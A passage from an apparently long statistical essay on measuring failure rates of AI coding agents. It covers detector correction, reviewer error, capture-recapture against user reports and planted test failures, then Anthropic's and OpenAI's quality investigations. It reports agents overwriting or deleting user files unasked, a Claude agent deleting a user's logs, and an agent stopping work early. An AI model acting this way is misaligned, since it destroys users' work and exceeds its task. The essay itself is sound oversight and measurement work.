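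The table shows standard errors for a true rate of 0.5. Two of the correction methods do worse than ignoring the detector, because its false alarms outnumber real failures by two to one. The detector helps most when the operator uses it to choose which sessions people read. The operator would have to read about 9,300 randomly chosen sessions to match the standard error in the last row.

Rogan-Gladen remains useful when the operator has an older validation set with a different share of failures, since prediction-powered inference needs human labels from a representative sample of the sessions being measured. When labels are few, ruling out implausible error rates also helps. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate, recall and false-alarm rate together, and keeps the last two within ranges that the human labels support.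 With items also grouped by the judge's confidence, its squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best competing method.

### Several sessions from the same user

All these calculations treat sessions as independent, but failures can cluster by user. In an extreme case, the imaginary agent's 5,000 failures all belong to 250 users, each of whom has a failure in all 20 of their sessions. If the operator picks 100 users at random and reads all 2,000 of their sessions, there is a 61% chance that none of those users is affected. The operator would then find no failures and conclude from the 3/n rule that the rate was below 0.15%, when it is actually 0.5%. It should have used n = 100, the number of users, which gives a limit of 3%.

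Choosing 2,000 sessions at random from the whole month largely avoids the problem, since few users would appear more than once. If the sample does contain many sessions per user, the operator can estimate the error by resampling. Each time, the operator draws users at random from the sample, allowing repeats, includes all of each drawn user's sessions and recalculates the rate. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. Fiedler applies the same principle when comparing models, resampling the questions but keeping both models' answers to each question together.

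False alarms can cluster too. If one developer's project triggered all 10 false alarms in the validation set, the interval of 0.5% to 1.8% for the false-alarm rate is too narrow.

### What Wink's 29.2% can tell us

At Meta, Nanda and colleagues' four classifiers for misbehaving coding agents marked 29.2% of sessions. If 80% of those sessions contained a failure, the classifiers correctly marked about 23% of all sessions, so the true failure rate is at least that high.

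The 23% is uncertain because the 80% requirement applied to each classifier separately, not to the combined total. The four classifiers produced 17,893 marks on 12,499 sessions. If a fifth of those marks were wrong, about 3,580 were false. In the worst case, each false mark fell on a different session that had no correct mark, and only about 21% of all sessions were correctly marked. If the false marks fell on sessions that another classifier had correctly marked, the original 29.2% could be right.

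Without knowing the detector's recall, we can't tell how high the true failure rate might be. The Rogan-Gladen formula doesn't solve this, because it requires both the recall and the false-alarm rate.

But Meta could find out by having people read a fairly small sample of unmarked sessions, because these failures are common. Suppose they read 300 and found failures in 30. Then between about 7% and 13% of all unmarked sessions would contain a failure, and if the 23% is right, the overall rate would be between 28% and 33%. A sample of 300 unmarked sessions from the imaginary agent would most likely contain no overwrites.

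### When reviewers disagree

All these corrections treat the human reviewer's answer as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that reviewers either agree or have a rule for settling their disagreements. In practice, reviewers overlook things and disagree about what counts as a failure.

Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations without seeing the automatic judge's scores. The readers agreed on 90% of the conversations, but one found a defect in 15 and the other in nine, giving failure rates of 19% and 11%. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.61 out of a possible 1. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had missed a real defect.

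Reviewers probably miss even more when failures are very rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes how people who seldom see a positive case become more likely to answer "no". Adding reviewers may not fix this, because people who read the same kind of material tend to make the same mistakes. If the imaginary operator's reviewers overlooked half the failures in unmarked sessions, they would find one failure in 2,000 sessions instead of two, and the detector's recall would appear to be 89% instead of 80%.

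Reviewers can also report failures that didn't happen, which distorts the estimate far more. Suppose a reviewer wrongly reports a failure in 0.5% of clean sessions. In the sample of 2,000 unmarked sessions, that adds about 10 false reports to the two real ones. The operator would estimate that the detector had missed about 5,900 failures instead of 1,000, and that the overall failure rate was 1% instead of 0.5%. As with a detector's false alarms, the rarer the failure, the more these false reports distort the estimate.

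The operator can catch most of these false reports by having a second person check each reported failure, which here means rereading only 12 sessions. It should also mix marked and unmarked sessions, so that failures are less rare in what people read, and hide the detector's verdict, so that people don't simply follow it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the human labels towards it.

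Disagreements about the definition are harder to fix. Suppose one reviewer counts an overwrite only if the user lost something that no program could regenerate, while another also counts overwrites of files that the user's tools would rebuild automatically. If the first confirms 200 of 1,000 marked sessions and the second confirms 350 of the same sessions, the correctly marked sessions amount to 0.28% of the month's total under the first definition and 0.49% under the second. The detector's recall also depends on which definition the operator uses. Reading more sessions would narrow the interval around each rate but would not remove the difference between them. A written rule with examples can settle many such cases before the review starts, and where it can't, the operator should publish a rate for each definition.

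## Matching reports to logged sessions to estimate what both miss

Reading unmarked sessions is a slow way to learn what a detector misses, because 2,000 of the imaginary agent's unmarked sessions contain only about two failures. But users have already reported 80 failures to the operator. If the operator can find the logged session behind each report, it can count how many of those sessions the detector marked and use that to estimate how many failures both the users and the detector missed.

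### Finding the session behind a report

Linking a report to its session is easiest when the user files it from inside the tool, because the software can attach the identifier that also labels the session's log. A forum post has no identifier, so the operator has to search its logs for details in the post, such as a date, a version number or the name of a lost file. Epidemiologists often match records by shared details too. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* lists a study of severe influenza that matched patients in two databases by hospital, sex, age (to within a year) and admission date (from one day early to seven days late).

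Dates are less reliable for matching reports of lost files. A developer may discover on Friday that the agent overwrote a file on Monday, so the session open when she complains will be the wrong one. The operator should look for the last session that changed the file. It also needs permission to read the transcript, which some users who report a loss will refuse.

A report from a user whose session failed may be about something other than that failure. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals with the complaints, legal claims and incident reports those hospitals received in 2004. Reviewers had found 498 adverse events in the records, meaning injuries caused by care rather than disease. Matching by patient linked 422 reports to the sampled records. Of these,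 83 concerned patients who had suffered an adverse event, and those patients had 70 adverse events in total. But when a researcher compared dates and descriptions, only 18 of the 70 events matched something in a report. An operator that matched only by account could count a complaint about slow replies as a report that the agent overwrote a file the same afternoon.

The Dutch team left out anonymous reports, and the operator should also leave out any report it can't link to a session. Suppose it could link only 60 of its 80 reports, and the detector had marked 48 of those 60 sessions, or 80%. If the operator kept the other 20 and counted them as failures the detector missed, the share would fall to 48 out of 80, or 60%. Leaving them out is safe as long as the detector would have found those failures about as often as the linked ones.

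### Four groups of failures

Suppose that the operator links all 80 reports, and that its detector marked 64 of the sessions behind them. People have also confirmed 4,000 of the detector's marks as real failures. The month's 5,000 failures then divide as follows:

| | Detected | Not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Not reported | 3,936 | 984 | 4,920 |
| Total | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

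The operator can't see the 984 failures in neither record, or the totals that include them.

The 16 failures that users reported and the detector missed are the most useful cases for improving the detector. Perhaps the agent deleted most of those files through a script, so the log contains one successful command and no file names. If so, the operator could start recording which files scripts delete.

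Users didn't report the 3,936 failures that appear only in the logs. The operator can use these log records to warn the people affected, possibly while a backup still exists, and to see which kinds of damage never lead to a complaint.

For the 64 failures in both records, the log shows which command did the damage, and the user can explain when she noticed it and what the file was worth. Users reported 64 of the 4,000 detected failures, or 1.6%, which matches the true reporting fraction.

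### The Lincoln-Petersen estimate

Capture-recapture estimates a total, including unseen cases, from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, tag and release them, and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

Here the user reports are the tags. The detector found 64 of the 80 reported failures. If it finds unreported failures equally often, its 4,000 detections are also 80% of the total:

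64 / 80 = 4,000 / total

Rearranging this gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

total = reported × detected / both = 80 × 4,000 / 64 = 5,000

The operator knows of 80 + 4,000 − 64 = 4,016 failures, so it can infer that 984 are in neither record.

The formula tends to overestimate the total when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when the overlap is zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a version that reduces this problem:

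total = (reported + 1) × (detected + 1) / (both + 1) − 1

For the imaginary agent, Chapman's formula gives 4,985, which is practically the same. The difference matters more when the numbers are small. With five reports, 50 detections and two failures in both, the original formula gives 125 and Chapman's gives 101. With no overlap, Chapman's formula would give 305, but the operator shouldn't rely on that estimate. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* had a milder version of this problem, and gives low overlap between its three lists as a possible reason for the wide uncertainty of its estimate.

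With 64 of 80 reported failures detected, the detector's recall could plausibly be from 70% to 87%, which puts the total between about 4,600 and 5,700. That range is much narrower than the one from reading 2,000 unmarked sessions (about 4,000 to 8,000), and the reports take the operator very little effort. But the narrower range accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the reported failures differ from the rest.

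### What the estimate assumes

Both lists must cover the same sessions, and neither can contain false entries. If the operator used all 13,950 marked sessions without checking them, the formula would give about 17,400 failures. Checking a random sample is enough to estimate how many are real. False reports also raise the estimate. If 20 more users blamed the agent for files that another program had deleted, and the detector correctly marked none of those sessions, the estimate would be 100 × 4,000 / 64, or 6,250.

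Each missed match also makes the estimate too high, because a failure on both lists is then counted as two. If the operator missed eight of the 64 matches, it would estimate about 5,700 failures.

The remaining assumptions are the hardest to satisfy. The lists should be independent, so that appearing on one doesn't change a failure's chance of appearing on the other, and every failure should have the same chance of capture. Unequal chances don't bias the estimate by themselves. For example, users can report large losses far more often than small ones, provided the detector finds large and small losses equally often. The estimate becomes biased when the same failures are easy for both users and the detector to find.

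Deleting an entire folder is an obvious failure both to the user and to a language model reading the log. Suppose that, because of such cases, the detector had found 76 of the 80 reported failures instead of 64. The estimate would be 80 × 4,000 / 76, or about 4,200, even though the agent caused 5,000 failures. The detector would appear to have 95% recall and to have missed about 210 failures, when it had actually missed 1,000.

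The estimate can also be too high. A developer who complains to the agent and gets her file back may not send a report, but her complaint makes the failure easy to find in the log. If unreported failures were easier to detect for this reason, and only 48 of the 80 reported ones had been detected, the estimate would be about 6,700.

The operator can't tell from the two lists alone whether this has happened. It would expect an overlap of 76 from an excellent detector, but also from an ordinary one that finds mostly the failures users report. The operator needs other evidence, such as the random samples from the previous section. Reading 2,000 of the unmarked sessions in which the agent deleted or replaced an existing file would be enough to rule out a figure as low as 210.

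Detectors built from complaints make this problem much more likely. The instructions for Meta's Wink classifiers, for instance, included real complaints as examples. If the imaginary operator used the same 80 reports to write its detector's instructions and to test the detector, the detector would probably do better on those 80 than on failures that nobody had described. The operator should test it on reports that arrived after the instructions were final, though these will probably still resemble the old ones. A later section describes a monitor said to have caught everything employees reported, which is a good sign but doesn't show whether it missed failures that nobody reported.

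### When one list feeds the other

Sometimes the operator creates the overlap itself. Its support staff might pass the 16 missed sessions to the people who run the detector, who add them to the list of confirmed detections. The list would then contain 4,016 detections, including all 80 reported failures, and the formula would give a total of 4,016, as if the detector had missed nothing. The operator can also create overlap by contacting users whose sessions the detector marked, if some of them respond by filing a report.

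Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured" and compare them to fish that somebody sets aside from the first catch and adds to the second. In one test, they invented a population of 200,000 people and three lists, with some people on two of the lists passed on to the third. A model that treated the lists as independent estimated 154,400 people, with a 95% interval from 153,700 to 155,100. Someone who saw only this narrow interval would not have known that the estimate was almost a quarter too low.

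The operator can avoid this by recording how each failure first got onto each list. It should count a session as detected only if the detector marked it without using a report, and count a report only if the user sent it before hearing from the operator.

### Splitting the failures, or adding a third list

If some failures are easier both to report and to detect, the operator can divide them into more similar groups and make a separate estimate for each, a method called stratifying. In the case where 76 of the 80 reported failures were detected, suppose that the agent destroyed half of the files by a direct command, which the user could see on the screen, and half through a script:

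| How the agent destroyed the file | Reported | Detected | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 70 | 2,500 | 70 | 2,500 |
| Script | 10 | 1,500 | 6 | 2,500 |
| All failures together | 80 | 4,000 | 76 | about 4,200 |

The separate estimates add up to the correct total of 5,000. The detector finds every failure in the first group but only 60% of those in the second. This difference does not show in the combined figures because seven-eighths of the reports come from the first group.

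Stratifying makes the estimates less precise because each group has fewer reports. Only 10 reports concern scripts, so the detector's recall for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, and the number of failures from about 1,800 to 4,800. Stratifying also works only for differences that the operator can see in each session it has found. For example, the operator can't divide failures by whether the user has opened the damaged file unless the log shows that.

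A third list of failures can help because the operator can see how the first two overlap among the failures on it. One useful list would be of sessions after which users soon restored an earlier version of a file, since some of those users will never have complained. If the detector found 95% of reported failures but only 75% of those that users had repaired without reporting, the operator would know that the reported failures were unusually easy to detect. The best third list comes from having people read a random sample of sessions, because a session's chance of being included doesn't depend on how visible the failure was.

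With other lists, the operator has to guess which ones influence each other. Jones and colleagues tried to estimate how many people in England used heroin, other opiates or crack cocaine. Their records of drug treatment, arrests and probation together named 192,551 people. Four of their models, each assuming different links between the lists, fitted the data perfectly but gave estimates from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing among such models would have picked the highest figure, which experts considered impossible. When prison records were added as a fourth list, the best-fitting model gave an even less plausible 1.6 million. Jones and colleagues recommend choosing a model based on knowledge of how people move between the lists. A company that runs its own detector and support desk at least knows how reports and detections move between the two.

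### Hospital records compared with reports

Hospitals offer the closest real parallel to the operator's calculation. In *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, Rolland, Garnier and colleagues (2021) searched a French university hospital's diagnosis codes for kidney injuries during 2017 and 2018. Specialists reviewed the cases and confirmed that drugs had caused 460 of them. Over the same period, the national drug safety system received reports of 67 genuine cases, 59 of which were among the 460. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 521 cases, with 53 on neither list, which means that 12.9% of cases were reported.

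Nobody had entered a code for kidney injury in any of the eight cases that appeared only in the reports. Reading such cases can therefore explain why a search misses some failures. But the reported cases were more severe than the others, with longer stays and more patients in intensive care. If severe cases were also more likely to get a code, more than 53 cases were missing from both lists.

A better-known comparison was published without the number needed for such an estimate. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) applied three methods to the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals. Reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool searched each patient's chart for clues, such as an abnormal test result or an antidote, and investigated any they found. A doctor then checked their conclusions. This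 method found 354 harmful events, while an automatic search of discharge codes found 35 and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had four. Staff had reported none of the eight events that ended in death.

The article doesn't say how many events more than one method found. The three counts add up exactly to the total of 393, and the same is true at every level of severity. Either the researchers credited each event to only one method, which seems much more likely, or no event appeared on two lists. If the lists of 354 and 35 events had no overlap, Chapman's formula would give almost 12,800 events, or 16 per patient. Yet a fuller review at one of the hospitals showed that the trigger tool had identified 95% of the patients who suffered any harm.

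If the researchers credited each event only once, the reporting systems may have contained more than four of the events, so the reporting fraction isn't necessarily 1%. The fuller review is better evidence of that fraction, because it found that the hospital's voluntary reports had identified none of the harmed patients. All the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the trigger tool and paid for part of the study, but that probably matters less for the voluntary reports' score of zero than for the tool's own score of 95%.

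The Dutch study provides a rough test of the Lincoln-Petersen estimate when both lists are reports. Of the 498 adverse events in the patients' records, staff had reported 10, patients or their relatives had reported nine, and one event was on both lists. Lincoln-Petersen gives 10 × 9 / 1, or 90 events, less than a fifth of the number in the records. The estimate may be low because staff and patients tended to notice the same events, or because of chance, since independent lists would share at least one event about one time in six. An operator comparing its support requests with public posts would have the same trouble getting a reliable estimate from a tiny overlap.

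### Software faults and AI incidents

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since well before coding agents existed. Two or more people inspect the same document or program, and the overlap between the faults they find gives an estimate of how many remain. The results have been mixed. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that even the model that had done best for inspections sometimes gave wildly wrong estimates. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* tested the method on naturally occurring faults in requirements documents for real student projects. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they were still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

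Bucholz and Laplante's *A dynamic capture-recapture model for software defect prediction* extends the method to users' reports of faults in released software. It estimates the number of distinct faults in the program, whereas the operator wants to know how many sessions went wrong. These counts can differ widely, because a single fault in how the agent handles linked folders might cause 3,000 of the 5,000 overwrites, and 50 others might cause one each.

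Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out this gap and propose a different calculation. They count s, the number of faults that appeared exactly once in n occasions on which a user met a fault. The fraction s/n estimates the chance that the next occasion will involve a fault nobody has seen yet. If the operator sorted its 4,000 confirmed detections by cause and found 40 causes that had each appeared once, about 1% of future detections would have a new cause.

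They tested this only on simulated data, and their "upper bound" holds only on average. With 20 equally common faults and 25 occasions, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of simulations. The calculation also needs a record of everyone who encounters each fault. Public lists of faults don't provide one, because people usually file a fault once however many users it affects. The operator's detections are better suited, but they omit any cause the detector can't recognise.

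There doesn't seem to be a published capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. The obvious lists to compare are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes several obstacles to matching them. The two lists define incidents slightly differently, the monitor includes stories that combine several events, and the database sometimes groups related events under one title. Both also rely heavily on published accounts, so they are likely to include the same widely covered incidents and miss those nobody wrote about, which would make the estimated total too small. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer collection of failures by AI agents, states that its counts can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

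### Planting known failures

The operator can also measure recall by creating failures itself. It sets up test projects away from users' work, makes an agent overwrite a file that the request gave it no reason to touch, and runs the logs through the detector. Because the operator knows what happened in every session, it doesn't need user reports or a long search for rare failures. It can include as many scripts and unnoticed overwrites as it wants, and add sessions with requested deletions to check whether the detector wrongly flags them.

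Planted failures may be easier to detect than real ones. Test projects are usually small, the sessions are short, and the planted overwrite is often the only notable event. In a real log, the same command might be one of 400, in a project where nobody wrote down which files mattered. People who plant failures will also tend to think of the same kinds of failure as those who wrote the detector, especially if the same people do both.

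Suppose that the detector marks 450 of 500 planted failures, a recall of 90%. Dividing the 4,000 confirmed detections by 90% gives about 4,400 failures, whereas dividing by 80%, the detector's recall on user-reported failures, gives 5,000. Reported failures are probably easier than average to detect, so if the detector does even better on the planted ones, the planted ones are too easy.

The operator can make the planted sessions harder to detect by starting from real sessions that users have agreed to share. It can rebuild the project, repeat the user's requests, and have the agent damage a file partway through. People who haven't seen the detector's instructions should choose the file and how to damage it. The operator can also give some planted sessions to the human reviewers, unannounced, to measure how many failures they overlook. Every planted session needs a hidden label so that the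 operator can remove it from the monthly count, since 500 planted overwrites would otherwise raise the imaginary agent's failure rate by a tenth.

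## When complaints revealed declines that tests had missed

An operator can be wrong about its failure rate and still notice when the rate changes. If an update doubled the imaginary agent's unrequested overwrites from 0.5% to 1% of sessions, the detector would mark 1.79% of sessions instead of 1.4%. The operator could then tell that the agent had got worse, as long as the detector's error rates hadn't changed.

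Twice between August 2025 and April 2026, users of Anthropic's models noticed a decline that the company's tests had missed. Both times, several faults overlapped, and most affected only part of the traffic, which makes a change much harder to detect.

### How many sessions it takes to see a change

Suppose the imaginary operator also tracks a broader failure, the agent not doing what the user asked, which normally happens in 10% of sessions. A new fault affects 0.8% of all sessions and raises the failure rate in those sessions to 50%. The overall failure rate then rises by 0.8% of 40 percentage points, or 0.32 points.

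To detect this, the operator compares a group of sessions from before the fault with a group from after it. If the failure rates are p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

sessions. The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

| Share of sessions affected | Overall failure rate | Sessions needed in each group |
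|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 10.32% | about 140,000 |
| 16% | 16.4% | about 435 |
| 100% | 50% | about 20 |

The fault is equally bad for the people it affects in all three rows. But the required number depends on the square of the difference between the rates, so it falls by a factor of more than 300 when the fault spreads from 0.8% to 16% of sessions.

The imaginary agent runs about 33,000 sessions a day, so 140,000 sessions is a little over four days' traffic. Benchmarks use far smaller samples. Marginlab, a public tracker, runs 50 coding tasks through Claude Code each day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the share of tasks solved must change by about 13.8 percentage points before one day's result counts as statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with 350 tasks and 2.3 points with 1,400.

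Short faults are especially hard for such a tracker to detect. In an online discussion of a daily 50-task test, Thariq Shihipar, of the Claude Code team, confirmed that a fault had entered the product on 26 January 2026 and that the team had removed it on 28 January. The fault would have been present for only two or three daily runs. A co-creator of SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, replied that much of the change in scores could be noise and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

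### August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the start of the first of the two declines to 5 August 2025. Some requests to the company's Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer conversations, and users got worse answers. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

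About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one misrouted message. Even at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted, if each message were routed independently. But the routing was "sticky", so once a conversation had reached the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too. Some people were therefore affected much more than others, and many noticed nothing.

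Two more faults appeared in late August. On 25 August, a configuration error on some servers made the models occasionally produce out-of-place text, such as a Thai word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. The error affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. At about the same time, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word). The rewrite exposed an old fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the hardware, and this fault sometimes excluded the most likely token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

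Anthropic's benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a syntax error and fixes it after the program fails can still pass a benchmark that scores only the finished work, but the user has waited longer and may have had to step in. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It did not run them continuously on the systems that served its users, where they could have caught the routing error.

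The complaints were hard to interpret too. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. The imaginary operator would have the same trouble. If 10% of its million sessions fail and users report 1.6% of those failures, it gets 1,600 reports a month, or about 53 a day. A fault affecting 0.8% of sessions would add fewer than two a day, while chance can move the daily count by 15 in either direction. A fault affecting 16% of sessions would add about 34 a day, and the operator would probably notice within a day or two.

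Complaints to Anthropic spiked on 29 August, but the company didn't immediately connect them to that day's server change, which had seemed routine. By then, three faults were causing different symptoms at different rates on different models and platforms. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud, so customers there could truthfully report no problems.

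Privacy controls slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it left the engineers short of examples they could use to reproduce the faults. A report submitted with its conversation was therefore more useful to them than the same conversation unread in the logs. Reports about Opus 3, for example, matched the compiler fault that Anthropic had already found in Haiku 3.5, and on 12 September Anthropic withdrew the new code from Opus 3 as well.

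### March and April 2026

The second decline came from Claude Code itself, and customers who called the models directly were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces it to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn in some sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
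| Instruction to write more briefly | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic gives no share of sessions or users for any of them.

Anthropic's tests had detected some effect from the first change. They showed slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits, and Anthropic considered this a good trade because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They could turn the effort back up, and Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most stayed on medium. The complaints showed how much the lost quality mattered to users, which a benchmark score can't measure.

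The second change contained a bug. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn. The agent continued working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Some also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly, which Anthropic believes the same bug caused.

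The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a benchmark task that runs without a break would never have triggered it. Staff were also using a different version, and an experiment that ran only inside the company made the problem harder to reproduce. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

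The third change was an instruction for the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in its final answer. Anthropic had tested this for several weeks and found no decline. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations with and without individual lines of the model's instructions, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

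A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means the share of tasks solved fell from 70% to 67%, the formula requires about 3,800 runs of each version. With 500 runs each, a test would miss the drop about five times in six. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. A company that runs many evaluations can also mistake a chance fall for a real decline. Chance is a less likely explanation here, because two models had similar falls.

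Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the reported problems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that executives initially attributed the complaints to deliberate changes in speed and token use. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback from inside Claude Code, or posted specific examples that others could reproduce, with making it possible to find and fix the problems.

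User reports can reveal more when they are linked to logs. During that period, a user on the forum Hacker News supplied the identifiers of five sessions, and Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts there as bcherny, read the transcripts. The logs showed that every request had used high effort, so the new default could not be to blame, and that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number. Cherny suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason. The user switched it off at his suggestion but still got poor results. Anthropic's later account does not list adaptive thinking among the three causes, so those five sessions may have had a problem that the account doesn't explain.

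### An audit by users

Some users searched their own logs for evidence. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude*, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a long analysis on Claude Code's public issue tracker on 2 April 2026. The analysis covered 6,852 session files from four programming projects, dated between 30 January and 1 April. A developer, Ben Vanik, posted the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), where he writes that the data was his and that Claude had produced the analysis.

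| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These changes are large, and measuring them didn't depend on anyone's memory or mood. Interruptions kept rising, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls at the end of March. The logs are good evidence that the agent behaved differently in these projects and that its user stopped it more often.

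The evidence for the cause of the decline is much weaker. The audit attributes the decline to a reduction in the model's reasoning and links it to the period between 5 and 12 March, when Claude Code began hiding reasoning from users. But Anthropic had lowered the default effort on 4 March, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of two changes made within days of each other. Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning didn't reduce it, so the audit had probably misread some of the data (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

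His objection doesn't explain all of the audit's findings. The audit also estimated the length of each piece of reasoning from a signature that Claude Code stores with it, and by this measure the typical length had fallen by 67% in late February, before the hiding began. Most of the fall in files read per edit also came before 4 March, so the three changes that Anthropic later identified can't have caused it. It might have been caused by adaptive thinking, which arrived with Opus 4.6 in early February, or by a change in the work.

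In February the developer ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, but in early March he moved to five to ten or more at once, across ten projects. He typed about as many prompts as before, but the recorded requests to the model rose 80-fold. An agent's ratio of reading to editing may well depend on the project and on how closely someone supervises the agent.

The audit also had little baseline data. Vanik says Claude had deleted his January logs, which held much of his work. The audit's percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the next two. The agent read 21.8 files per edit in the week of 26 January and 6.3 a week later, so the steepest fall happened within the period that the audit treats as normal.

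Some of the other measures are less convincing. A script that looked for phrases such as "good stopping point" and stopped the agent from quitting early triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But according to the audit, nobody had needed the script in the good period, and its phrases came from incidents in the bad one, so the lack of earlier triggers is weak evidence of a change. The audit also tested a theory that Claude reasoned less during American working hours. After early March, the estimated reasoning was shorter outside those hours, yet the audit concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning based on demand.

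The audit used logs from one developer, so it also couldn't show how many others were affected. He could have learned more about the cause by saving about 50 finished tasks from February, with the project files as they were at the start of each task, and repeating them in March at both effort settings. That would have kept the work constant while the agent changed.

### A wave of complaints with no large fault behind it

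Complaints that proved right are easy to pick out in hindsight. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) reported on one of the August 2025 faults and called it notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. He gave no examples of unfounded complaints, and well-documented ones are scarce because a company that finds nothing has little to publish.

OpenAI's Codex is the closest case. Public complaints increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025, although neither OpenAI's main product statistics nor its staff's own use showed an obvious problem. The company assigned a group of engineers to spend a week solely on proposing and testing explanations. At the end of October, the team reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) that it had found no conclusive large fault that would explain a steady decline.

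The developers found several small problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so they removed it. A bug in how the software restricts the model's choice of tokens made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When the agent failed to apply an edit to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote a new one, so the file was lost if the user interrupted the agent after the deletion and before the rewrite.

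Changes in how people used Codex may explain more of the complaints. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary, and OpenAI's tests confirmed that results get worse each time this happens within a session. More sessions were becoming long enough to be summarized, and users were connecting more outside tools. If these changes led to the complaints, users were right that their results had got worse, even without a new fault in Codex.

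Users also complained that tasks took much longer, although OpenAI had measured faster response times. In some of the reported sessions, the agent was retrying commands with longer and longer time limits. The users and the company could both have been right, because a task can take longer even if the system answers each request faster.

OpenAI was investigating its own product, and a week's search can miss faults. Anthropic's staff had at first failed to reproduce the faults of March 2026. But OpenAI searched broadly, testing many versions of Codex and two months of changes to the model's instructions, and reviewing more than 100 changes to the system that passes requests to the model. It seems unlikely that this search missed a large general fault, but it might have missed one that occurred only in an unusual kind of session.

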